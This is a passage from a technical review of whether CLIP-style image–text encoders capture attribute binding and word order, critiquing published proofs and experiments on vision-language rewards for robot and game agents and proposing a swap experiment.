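According to three further theorems, there are also "pseudo-optimal" text encoders, which reach the same optimum but ignore certain edits. Each theorem's premise is that two captions have the same vector, and its conclusion is that a wrong caption has this vector too.

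| Edit | Two captions with the same vector | Wrong caption |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | "a white cat and a black dog play", "a black dog and a white cat play" | "a white dog and a black cat play" |
| Replace | "a horse on the grass", "the grass under a horse" | "the grass on a horse" |
| Add | "flowers", "no flowers" | "no flowers" |

In the swap example, the two starting captions mean the same thing, so a good encoder may well give them the same vector. At each position, the construction then accepts the word from either caption. Taking "white" from the first caption, "dog" from the second, and so on produces the wrong caption. According to the theorem, the pseudo-optimal encoder gives the same vector to every such mixture that rearranges the original words.

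The proof has a gap at this step. Let $A_j$ be the set of contents whose sentence has the first caption's word in position $j$, and $B_j$ the corresponding set for the second caption. The proof uses the equation

$$\Big(\bigcap_j A_j\Big) \cup \Big(\bigcap_j B_j\Big) = \bigcap_j \,(A_j \cup B_j).$$

The right side is generally larger, because the left side contains only contents that match one of the captions in every position, while the right side also contains those that match the first caption in some positions and the second in others. These mixtures are the wrong captions that the theorem is about, so using the equation assumes what the proof should show. The constructed encoder also agrees with the true-optimal one on every sentence the model can generate, so it detects every swap that the true-optimal encoder detects.

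The loss depends only on captions that occur in the training data. If "a white dog and a black cat play" never occurs, the text encoder can give it any vector, including that of the correct caption, without changing the loss. If it occurs with its own pictures, a text encoder that gives both captions the same vector can match all the pictures perfectly only if the image encoder also fails to distinguish their pictures. The encoders then no longer recover the shared content, unless that content leaves out which animal is white. So the objective permits order-invariance for swaps missing from the data, and penalises it only slightly for rare ones.

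The theorem on additions proves less than the other two because, in the example, it assumes that the optimal encoder already gives "flowers" and "no flowers" the same vector, which is nearly the conclusion.

None of the theorems covers the image encoder. Chen and colleagues consider image generation too different from language to analyze in the same way, and rely instead on the modality gap, a roughly constant distance between image vectors and the vectors of their captions. But if this gap adds the same offset to every text vector, the offset cancels in $\mathbf{u}_1 - \mathbf{u}_2$ and leaves the binding signal unchanged.

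An experiment meant to support the theorems used the A-distance to compare text vectors of SugarCrepe captions with those of edited captions. The A-distance usually equals $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of a classifier that tries to separate the two groups. The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it makes no mistakes.

| Edit | Ordinary training | Training with edited captions as wrong answers |
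|---|---|---|
| Swap | 1.06 | 1.91 |
| Replace | 0.98 | 1.86 |
| Add | 1.01 | 1.84 |

Chen and colleagues take the lower values as a sign that pseudo-optimal encoders exist. But under the usual formula, a distance of 1.06 means an error rate of 23.5%, whereas an encoder that ignored swaps completely would have a distance of 0 and an error rate of 50%. The experiment shows that training on edited captions makes them easier to separate, but it doesn't show that ordinary training merges them.

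Even if the theorems held in full, they would show only that order-insensitive encoders exist. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence of which encoder training finds in practice. The encoder used to compute the reward is only partially identifiable, because several encoders fit the same data, and each gives the robot a different reward for the same instruction. Unlimited data of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity, but captions that include the missing swaps, with matching pictures, would.

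Using edited captions as wrong answers, as NegCLIP does, also changes what the objective rewards. When Chen and colleagues added captions with two successive edits, NegCLIP's average accuracy on replaced, swapped and added concepts rose from 57.2% to 59.0% with one set of training captions and from 68.0% to 68.9% with a larger set.

### A proof from geometry

Kang and colleagues ask whether any encoders, however trained, could place pictures and sentences correctly on a sphere of unit vectors. Write $\mathbf{i}(\cdot)$ for the vector of a picture and $\mathbf{t}(\cdot)$ for that of a text. They place a picture of a cube and a sphere where it is as similar as possible to pictures of each object alone and as dissimilar as possible to pictures of all other objects. If the vectors of all objects add up to roughly zero, the best position is the normalised sum,

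$$\mathbf{i}(\text{cube}, \text{sphere}) = \frac{\mathbf{i}(\text{cube}) + \mathbf{i}(\text{sphere})}{\lVert \mathbf{i}(\text{cube}) + \mathbf{i}(\text{sphere}) \rVert}.$$

Next, they assume that colouring an object shifts its vector slightly towards the word for the colour:

$$\mathbf{i}(\text{red cube}) = (1 - \delta)\,\mathbf{i}(\text{cube}) + p\,\mathbf{t}(\text{red}).$$

Here $\delta$ is small, and $p$ is the number that gives the vector length one. It depends only on $\delta$ and on the cosine between $\mathbf{i}(\text{cube})$ and $\mathbf{t}(\text{red})$. If "red" is equally similar to cubes and spheres, $p$ is the same for both shapes. Let $q$ be the corresponding number for blue. Then

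$$\begin{aligned} \mathbf{i}(\text{red cube}) + \mathbf{i}(\text{blue sphere}) &= (1 - \delta)\big(\mathbf{i}(\text{cube}) + \mathbf{i}(\text{sphere})\big) + p\,\mathbf{t}(\text{red}) + q\,\mathbf{t}(\text{blue}) \\ &= \mathbf{i}(\text{blue cube}) + \mathbf{i}(\text{red sphere}). \end{aligned}$$

Both scenes have the same sum and therefore the same vector, so $\mathbf{v}_1 - \mathbf{v}_2 = 0$ and no text encoder could produce a binding signal.

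The neutrality of the objects is the easiest of the calculation's three assumptions to accept, because a single set of neutral objects and colours is enough to rule out an ideal embedding, and coloured blocks are a plausible example. If red were more typical of spheres than of cubes, $p$ would differ between them, and so would the two sums. With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, $p$ is 0.436 when the cosine is 0 and 0.292 when the cosine is 0.2.

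Superposition is a stronger assumption than it looks. Kang and colleagues require only that a picture be more similar to the names of objects it shows than to the names of absent ones. The normalised sum meets this requirement, but so do many vectors near it.

The most questionable assumption is that a colour shifts every object along the same text vector. Kang and colleagues themselves call it strong. Their requirements are only that a red cube be closer to "red" than a cube of another colour is, so the shift could also have a part specific to red cubes.

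For example, suppose cube, sphere, red, blue and the four coloured pieces each have their own direction, all eight perpendicular. Each piece is a unit vector with an entry of 0.9 for its shape, 0.3 for its colour and $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.316$ for its own direction, and each scene is the normalised sum of its pieces. The scene with the red cube and blue sphere then has a cosine of 0.9 with the scene with the blue cube and red sphere. If each caption has the same vector as its picture, correct captions score 1 and swapped captions score 0.9.

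These vectors meet all the requirements for objects and colours, including superposition and neutrality, and still keep the binding. The vector format therefore does not force order-invariance. For eight colours and three shapes, the scheme needs 8 + 3 + 24 = 35 directions, far fewer than the 512 entries of a typical CLIP vector.

Kang and colleagues tested a looser version of their assumption, in which each shift also includes random noise. The cosine between the two scenes stayed close to 1. But they require only that it be less than 1, and even a small difference can change which scene a robot prefers. Testing with random noise also provides little evidence about a component that is the same for all red cubes.

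Their proof for spatial relations has a similar weakness. A picture shares an object's location with a second picture and a spatial relation with a third, so the part of its vector that encodes layout should have a positive dot product with that of each. The proof moves pictures away from false captions as strongly as towards true ones. With perpendicular caption vectors $\mathbf{t}_1$, $\mathbf{t}_2$ and $\mathbf{t}_3$, the layout parts are proportional to

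$$\mathbf{t}_1 + \mathbf{t}_2 + \mathbf{t}_3, \qquad \mathbf{t}_1 + \mathbf{t}_2 - \mathbf{t}_3, \qquad -\mathbf{t}_1 - \mathbf{t}_2 + \mathbf{t}_3.$$

The first part has a dot product of 1 with the second part but −1 with the third. If false captions have zero weight instead of negative weight, the second and third parts become $\mathbf{t}_1 + \mathbf{t}_2$ and $\mathbf{t}_3$. The first part's dot products with them are then 2 and 1, and the contradiction disappears.

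An earlier impossibility proof sets even stricter requirements for the embedding. In *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, Brody (2023) requires every true description to have a cosine of exactly 1 with its picture and every false one a cosine of −1. The caption "a red cube or a blue sphere" is true of a picture of either object, so the embeddings of both pictures must point in the same direction as the caption's, and therefore as each other. But a reward only has to rank the right scene above the wrong one, and Brody leaves open whether a system with less than perfect cosines could work.

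### Comparing patches with words

Kang and colleagues conclude that a better score must use more than one vector for each picture and each caption. CLIP's encoders also compute a vector for each patch of the picture and each token (a word or part of a word) of the caption, but these aren't used in the ordinary score. Kang and colleagues calculate the cosine between every patch vector and every token vector, which gives a table of 30 × 197 numbers. In the rows for relation words such as "left of", they replace the cosines with fixed random numbers, so that each relation has a recognisable pattern. A small convolutional network then computes the score from local patterns in the table.

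They trained this network on about 20,000 examples, including captions with swapped attributes and reversed relations, and left CLIP unchanged. One version used synthetic pictures and another used COCO photographs. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Score | CLEVR-bind | Natural Colors | ARO attributes | What'sUp | COCO positions | Visual Genome positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
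| CLIP | 20.2 | 63.1 | 61.8 | 30.5 | 48.9 | 51.5 |
| NegCLIP | 21.8 | 79.2 | 72.4 | 33.2 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| SigLIP | 13.3 | 53.6 | 48.4 | 26.0 | 47.4 | 51.1 |
| Patch-by-token, synthetic | 31.0 | 93.6 | 60.9 | 62.6 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Patch-by-token, COCO | 39.9 | 95.7 | 68.1 | 63.7 | 72.4 | 67.0 |

The new score helps most with positions, where the ordinary cosine does little better than guessing. This makes sense, because a patch's place in the table records where it is in the picture. On CLEVR-bind, Lewis and colleagues' test with coloured shapes, the best accuracy is still only 39.9%.

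The new network also trained on swaps, whereas CLIP and SigLIP did not, so the comparison doesn't show that single vectors are the problem. To check whether the training data explained the difference, Kang and colleagues trained CLIP on the same synthetic data, which left its accuracy on What'sUp at 25.5%. A small network that received only CLIP's two final vectors reached 25.4%. They take these results as support for their claim that no adjustment of the final vectors can help.

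But a small transformer given the full table of cosines reached only 29.4%, while the convolutional network reached 62.6% with the same input. A result near chance can therefore come from the network or its training, even when the input contains the needed information. The linear map from the earlier tests also scored far above chance on What'sUp, using only CLIP's final vectors.

### Bindings that the encoders store differently

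The geometric proof does not describe the trained CLIP model. If CLIP gave both bindings the same vector, no classifier could identify the binding from that vector and no linear map could restore it. The earlier probes identify the binding, and the earlier linear map restores it.

Koishigarina and colleagues also compared how the two encoders store the binding. A linear probe's weights show the directions in which an encoder represents each object's colour. The cosine between the image probes' weights and the text probes' weights was only 0.20 on CLEVR, 0.18 on PUG:SPAR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE. After the linear map, it was 0.75, 0.78 and 0.65. They suggest that the encoders never aligned these directions because the training objective doesn't depend on binding. This hypothesis fits the tiny loss from ignoring order in the batch calculation.

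Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, reply to the geometric argument. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging the vectors of all the scenes that contain it. Adding the vectors of two objects accounted for 90% of the variance in CLIP's vectors for two-object captions and 78% for CLEVR pictures. For an untrained text encoder, the figure was 47%. CLIP's scene vectors are thus roughly superpositions of object vectors, but this doesn't erase the binding, because each object's vector still encodes which colour belongs to which shape.

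They confirmed this by subtracting one object's vector from the vector of a CLEVR picture and adding the vector of the same object with a change, such as a different colour. Probes read the edited vectors with 98% accuracy.

The difficulty comes from how CLIP builds the object vectors. Uselis and colleagues found that a simple neural network could not predict these vectors from the objects' concepts. CLIP seems to combine the concepts differently for different objects, as if it had memorised each combination separately. The two encoders can then produce vectors that don't match for combinations that were not in their training data.

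A more systematic rule could give each piece one extra entry, the product of a number for its color (1 for red, −1 for blue) and a number for its shape (1 for cube, −1 for sphere). The entries for the red cube and the blue sphere add up to 2, while those for the blue cube and the red sphere add up to −2. This entry alone separates the two scenes, and the rule also works for a piece that was missing from the training data.

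Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes with several objects. When the training data included enough combinations of concepts, the encoders learned to combine concepts by multiplication and handled new combinations correctly. With little data, they recognised the individual concepts of new objects but not the objects themselves. Separate encoders compared by cosine similarity can therefore learn binding, at least in small artificial worlds. These worlds have few concepts, so swapped scenes may occur together far more often than they do among captions from the web.

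Recent theory about the optimum of contrastive training suggests the same conclusion, although it concerns a different property. In *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) study hierarchies, such as whether "animal" is closer to "dog" than to "car". They keep the image vectors fixed and let training choose the text vectors freely. At the optimum, the text vectors violate the hierarchy no more often than the image vectors violate or nearly violate it.

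The same setup gives a simple result for binding if the loss is linear in the scores. Let $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ be the average image vector. The best text vector for a caption then points in the direction of $\mathbf{v} - \bar{\mathbf{v}}$, where $\mathbf{v}$ is the vector of the caption's own picture. For a scene and its swapped version, let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the lengths of $\mathbf{v}_1 - \bar{\mathbf{v}}$ and $\mathbf{v}_2 - \bar{\mathbf{v}}$, and $\varphi$ the angle between them. The binding signal is

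$$c = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(n_1 + n_2)(1 - \cos\varphi),$$

which is positive unless the two directions are the same. So if both captions occur in the data with their own pictures, and the image encoder keeps the binding, the optimal text vectors use it. CLIP's weak signal must come from something this setup leaves out. Swapped captions may be too rare, the text encoder may be unable to set each caption's vector independently, or training may stop before it reaches the optimum.

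Memorised combinations would also explain why the linear map failed on Lewis and colleagues' data until every colour–shape pair appeared in training. A designer who uses such a map to repair a reward should therefore train the map on every combination that users might request.

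## Agents trained on image–text rewards

If an image–text reward is the same for a goal and its swapped version, an agent asked for one scene should often build the other and earn full reward. When several scenes tie, it should prefer the nearest. An experiment can show this only if the swapped goal makes sense, the agent can reach both scenes, the score responds to the individual concepts, and someone records which scene the agent reached. Failure to build the requested scene is not enough evidence, because it may have other causes. The published experiments only partly meet these conditions. The calculations that apply earlier formulas to them, and the experiment proposed at the end, do not come from the studies.

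### Single poses and pairs of blocks

Rocamonde and colleagues trained their simulated humanoid on eight poses. A rater watched 100 runs per pose and counted a run as successful if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time steps. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raised arms and the splits. It was 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for crossed arms and standing on one leg.

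These goals hardly test whether a reward captures how words combine. "A humanoid robot kneeling" has no sensible rearrangement, so an order-invariant reward loses no information about the goal. A better test for the same robot would be "left arm raised, right arm lowered" and "right arm raised, left arm lowered", since it could reach both poses.

In the same study, agents learned nothing from CLIP's score in MountainCar, a standard task in which a car must climb a hill, when the program drew the hill as a bare curve. With realistic textures for the mountain and the car, they succeeded every time under most regularisation settings. An agent's failure in a schematic environment is therefore weak evidence that the reward cannot tell goals apart.

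Rocamonde and colleagues also used a measure called EPIC distance to evaluate rewards without training agents. For tasks with a goal state, a low distance means that the reward separates states labelled as goals from the other labelled states. The distance can be low even for a reward that does not distinguish between swapped goals, if the labelled states include no swapped scenes.

*Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022) tested plain CLIP scores as rewards. An agent learned to balance a double pendulum from these scores, but they failed for three goals involving two objects: pushing two pucks together, stacking a yellow block on a red one, and placing a yellow block to the right of a red one.

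Order-invariance can't explain the failure with the pucks, because the goal was "a yellow object close to a blue object", which means the same thing if the colours are swapped. When the researchers plotted the score for a series of pictures, it rose as the objects approached each other but dipped in the closest picture. An agent that maximised the score would therefore stop before bringing the objects that close.

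Stacking and placing goals still make sense when their objects are swapped. But both blocks are in view throughout, so a reward that only counted colours and shapes would be constant, and the agent would learn nothing. The failures are consistent with this prediction, but a noisy or misplaced score would explain them equally well.

Mahmoudieh and colleagues addressed this by separating what is in the picture from where it is. For each phrase, such as "red block", they computed a heat map of the parts of the picture that contribute most to CLIP's score, and took the brightest point as the object's position. Simple rules then turned these positions into captions. For example, an object with a smaller horizontal coordinate than another is "on the left of" it. They trained a new contrastive model on pictures captioned this way. The agent received a reward of 1 if the goal sentence scored higher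 than a set of wrong goals, and 0 otherwise. The agent learned all three tasks about as well as with a reward computed from the objects' true positions.

This success fits the idea that ordinary captions contain too few swaps. The researchers placed the objects at random, so the new captions should have included both orders of the same two blocks many times. The comparison with wrong goals can also help. If these include the swapped goal, the comparison removes any bias towards one of the two pictures, much like subtracting the swapped instruction's score. In the notation of the swap tests, the reward is then right for both scenes exactly when $c > |b|$.

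The method still relies on CLIP to find each object. Colour is enough to identify a block when the blocks have the same shape, but on the tray, "red cube" might also highlight the red sphere or the blue cube.

### A baseline that learned nothing

Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, used Rocamonde and colleagues' method as a baseline in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds where the agent, a red triangle, has to find keys, open doors and reach a goal. With the CLIP reward, the agent made no progress on any task. The researchers suggest two causes, CLIP's weak spatial reasoning and its difficulty with abstract pictures, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Given the MountainCar result, the abstract pictures alone could explain the failure.

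The sentences may have added to the problem. One goal is that the agent has picked up both keys and opened both doors, a history that a single picture may not show. The baseline sentence, that the agent has not picked up any key and has not opened any door, shares most of its words with the goals. If CLIP's text encoder gives little weight to "not", the goal and baseline vectors nearly coincide, and the direction between them, which the regularisation depends on, carries little information about the task.

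On the harder tasks, agents with the ordinary game reward made no progress either, even with a bonus for exploration, so the tasks were too difficult to show what was wrong with CLIP's score in particular. If the score could not tell two goals apart, the agent would make progress towards the wrong scene rather than making none.

The method that did succeed used a language model to write a small program that rewards each sub-goal. To detect an open yellow door, the program checks for a single object that is a door, yellow and open. The reward therefore depends on which properties belong to which object, so an open red door next to a closed yellow one doesn't count.

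### Rewards that ignore the order of events

The closest existing test concerns order in time. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents on three games: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with several rooms; Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game; and a Minigrid task that requires touching several objects in a given order. The agents followed a list of instructions. One reward model, Pixl2R, compared the current instruction with the latest frame, and another, ELLM-, compared it with a stretch of recent play. Once the rewards for an instruction reached a cap, the program moved on to the next one.

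The researchers first fine-tuned the encoders on each game, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar pictures. They used about 80,000 captioned snippets for Minigrid and Crafter and about 300 for Montezuma. On ordinary test pairs from Crafter, the CLIP version of ELLM- accepted 97% of the matching pairs, and 98% of the pairs it accepted matched.

They then altered matching pairs of play and instruction so that the play no longer fulfilled the instruction.

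| Change | Does a multiset change? |
|---|---|
| Play the frames in reverse | no |
| Join two sub-tasks and swap their order in either the play or the text | no |
| Negate the instruction ("do not ...", "avoid ...") | yes, it gains a word |
| Join two sub-tasks and cut one from either the play or the text | yes, it loses half its content |

All four kinds kept high scores. Order-invariance predicts this for the first two. For the other two, a score based on word counts would also fall only moderately. If the two sub-tasks share no concepts and are equally long, cutting one leaves a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with the original. The high scores fit an approximately order-invariant reward, but that reward could also be insensitive in other ways.

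The next table shows what agents achieved within a million frames. The score combines the success rates for the individual sub-tasks. Scores can be compared only within a column. The exploration bonus, called DEIR, rewards an agent for novel observations.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
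| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R with exploration bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- with exploration bonus | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

On their own, the image–text rewards were worse than no added reward in all three games, though only slightly in Montezuma. In Minigrid and Crafter they also cancelled much of the benefit of the exploration bonus.

These results don't isolate the effect of goals that the reward cannot tell apart. In Montezuma, agents collected rewards for falling off cliffs, which is not a rearrangement of any instruction. In Minigrid, the reward models often missed real successes, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the abstract images. In Crafter, the fixed list of instructions also hindered the agents because it didn't account for zombie attacks.

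### Simulated errors

To remove such complications, Huang and colleagues also computed rewards directly from the internal state of Montezuma's Revenge. The agents had to get through three rooms and leave by a particular door. All also received an exploration bonus, this time RND. The results are averages over five training runs, and a higher figure in the last column means faster learning.

| Simulated reward | Success rate | Learning speed |
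|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small extra rewards near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Order of the instructions ignored | 16.7% | 0.051 |

The last row comes closest to isolating an order-invariant reward, because the program recognised every sub-task perfectly and ignored only the order. Agents often fixated on the final instruction, to walk left to the door, before fetching the key. They settled for a reward close to the start, as the robot on the track does.

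An agent that completes every sub-task still earns the maximum under this reward, though, so the intended behaviour remains optimal and the agents failed to find it. On the tray, the wrong arrangements are optimal too, so better exploration would not help. The experiment shows that ignoring order can ruin learning even in the milder case.

In another simulation, Huang and colleagues compared missing rewards with false ones. One version withheld the reward for some true sub-goals, and the other added a reward of 0.1 in some irrelevant states. The false rewards did more damage, although each was a tenth the size of a true one. A reward for a swapped scene is also a false reward, and it is as large as the true one if the reward function is exactly order-invariant.

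Huang and colleagues support this with a theoretical argument. They treat the added reward as an estimate of the best return available from each state, and split an agent's shortfall into regret, which comes from imperfect learning, and bias, which comes from the changed reward. A known bound limits the bias if the estimate is suitably pessimistic. Overestimates remove this bound, and they conclude that the bias can then grow without limit. But the bias can't exceed 1 in their setting, because the whole task is worth at most 1 and regret is never negative. The argument doesn't show how much harm overestimates cause.

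### What a threshold can repair

Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI, pays a reward only once per instruction, when the score passes a threshold. They set the threshold using known matching pairs, with the aim that at least 90% of them should pass. BiMI also subtracts a penalty $p(l)$, which is larger for instructions that triggered rewards often in the previous round of training:

$$r = \max\big(\mathbf{1}\{\text{score} \ge \hat{q}\} - p(l), \; 0\big).$$

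| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixl2R, threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| ELLM-, threshold only | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| ELLM-, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The threshold alone more than doubled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid but made little difference in Montezuma. The penalty hurt performance in Crafter, where agents have to repeat actions such as drinking water. BiMI with the exploration bonus did 53% to 60% better than the bonus alone in Montezuma, about the same in Minigrid and much worse in Crafter.

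A threshold can't separate scenes that tie, because either all of them pass or none does. The penalty doesn't help, since it is the same for every scene under a given instruction. With near-ties, a threshold can remove a useful difference. If the requested tray scores 0.31 and a swapped one 0.28, a threshold of 0.27 makes the two rewards equal. Only a threshold between the two scores would keep them apart. BiMI's gains must therefore come from removing other false rewards.

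Adding a CLIP score doesn't always hurt. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) adds one to hand-written rewards for simulated robots and reports faster learning and higher success rates than with the hand-written rewards alone. One of its goals, "The cabinet drawer is fully open", names a single object and can't be reordered into another sensible goal. The hand-written reward can also distinguish scenes that get similar CLIP scores.

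The score includes a penalty for similarity to the initial picture, which could help when a robot starts in the swapped scene. With a plain order-invariant reward, the robot gets the most reward by leaving everything as it is. If the image encoder preserves the binding, the penalty makes this less rewarding. But the penalty favors any visible change, not just the correct rearrangement, and it doesn't help if the two scenes have the same image vector.

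### Generative models as reward models

More recent work often replaces the cosine with a generative model that scores a video of the robot against the instruction. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 videos of real robots. The models rated progress from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The average error ranged from 0.67 points for RoboReward 8B, which the researchers had trained for this task, to 1.61 for a small general-purpose model. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, trained on robotics data, averaged 0.91.

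They then used three sources of reward to train a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The results show that errors in the reward affect a trained robot, but the errors that Lee and colleagues describe concern what happened in a video and are not swaps of one object for another. Gemini gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that never opened the drawer, and 2 out of 5 to one that did. Its description of the first video had the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. It also gave full marks while the monkey was still hanging above the towel.

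RoboReward's training data come closer to the problem of merged goals. Most robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created failed examples by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot also served as a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also created failures by cutting some videos short. Without these two kinds of added failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45. Changing the instruction could also mean swapping two objects in it, although the pepper example changes the task instead.

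Their scoring rules give a swapped scene partial credit, since a result with the wrong object or the wrong main spatial relation can still get 3 out of 5. Suppose a task ends as soon as the robot has built a scene, and the discount factor is 0.97, as in their robot experiment. A swapped scene worth 3 then earns more discounted reward than the correct scene worth 5 if it takes at least 17 fewer steps, because $5 \times 0.97^{17} \approx 2.98$. The robot could therefore earn more from a nearby swapped scene even if the reward model applied these rules perfectly.

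### Splitting one goal into several

A reward model can also make the opposite mistake by giving different rewards for two descriptions of the same goal. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (RoboRMBench)*, using 2,390 of Lee and colleagues' videos and 21,673 paraphrased instructions. In one example, a model gave the same video 1 point for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 points for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

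Three other models all had to rate each paraphrase as having the same meaning as the original. In a test, this filter caught 24 of the 25 paraphrases that a person thought had changed the meaning. The table gives the share of videos that got 1 or 2 points under one wording and 4 or 5 under another.

| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action described as result, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
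| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |

A video counts if even one paraphrase reverses the verdict, so these shares grow with the number of paraphrases. A single paraphrase reverses the verdict less often, in 10.1% of cases for GPT-5.1 with the last kind of rewording.

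Jeung and colleagues also had models pick the best of 20 recorded runs. Models that contradicted themselves more often tended to pick worse runs, with a correlation of 0.88 across 11 models. However, this tested how well models choose among recordings, not how well agents learn from their rewards. An agent trained with one fixed wording never encounters the contradiction, because it learns only from the reward that wording produces. Two users who want the same thing but word it differently may therefore get robots that behave differently.

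A reward model merges two goals $g$ and $h$ when $R_g = R_h$ although different states fulfil them, and splits them when $R_g \neq R_h$ although the same states fulfil both. Invented scores for a video of a red cube to the left of a blue sphere illustrate how one model can do both.

| Instruction | Correct | Merges only | Splits only | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cube left of blue sphere | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
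| blue sphere right of red cube | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| blue sphere left of red cube | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| red cube right of blue sphere | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows what a reward that counts words might produce. A paraphrase test compares the first two rows, and a swap test compares the first row with the third. Both tests are needed because the model that only merges passes the paraphrase test perfectly, and the model that only splits passes the swap test.

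Remedies for splitting can increase merging. Jeung and colleagues found that averaging a model's scores over several paraphrases reduced contradictions. But averaging the scores in the last column over each pair of synonymous instructions makes all four scores 3. The four scores also become equal whenever an order-invariant reward has to treat synonyms alike.

They also trained a model with a penalty for scoring paraphrases of an instruction differently. A model that ignored the instruction would avoid this penalty, so only the other part of the training objective, which rewards accurate scores, trains the model to distinguish goals. It trains the model to distinguish swapped goals only if the training data include them.

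### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here trains agents on both members of a swapped pair with an ordinary image–text reward and counts how often they reach each scene. The tray would suit this experiment. One group of agents would learn from "red cube left of blue sphere" and another from "blue cube left of red sphere", and both groups would have all four pieces available.

Before training, the experimenter would photograph all 21 states, including the half-filled trays, and score each photograph against both sentences. These scores and the number of steps to each tray predict which trays are optimal. Using realistic pictures and checking that the model recognises each piece on its own would guard against the problem seen in MiniGrid.

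Each group of agents would need a comparison group trained on the true reward, with the same learning algorithm and the same amount of practice. The possible causes of failure would then lead to different results.

| Cause | With the true reward | With the image–text reward |
|---|---|---|
| Several trays tie | requested tray | trays from the same class, in the same proportions for both instructions |
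| The score favours one tray whatever the instruction | requested tray | the same tray for both instructions |
| The model doesn't recognise the pieces | requested tray | often trays outside the class |
| The learning algorithm is too weak | various trays | various trays |

Another group of agents could learn from a simulated reward that is exactly order-invariant, as in the experiment with Montezuma's Revenge. If these agents spread across the trays differently from those trained on the image–text reward, the image–text score still differs somewhat within the class.

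The experiment could be small. If the reward is the same for both instructions, separately trained agents are equally likely to reach any given tray under either instruction, so the average success rate can't exceed 1/2. With 20 agents per instruction, the chance that at least 28 of the 40 succeed would then be less than 1%. If a four-way tie were broken at random, about 10 successes would be typical.

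The experimenter could then make the red cube slower to fetch and train new agents. If the four trays score equally, agents in both groups should switch to the blue cube and the red sphere. The second group's success rate would rise and the first group's would fall to almost zero, even though the instructions and scores had not changed.
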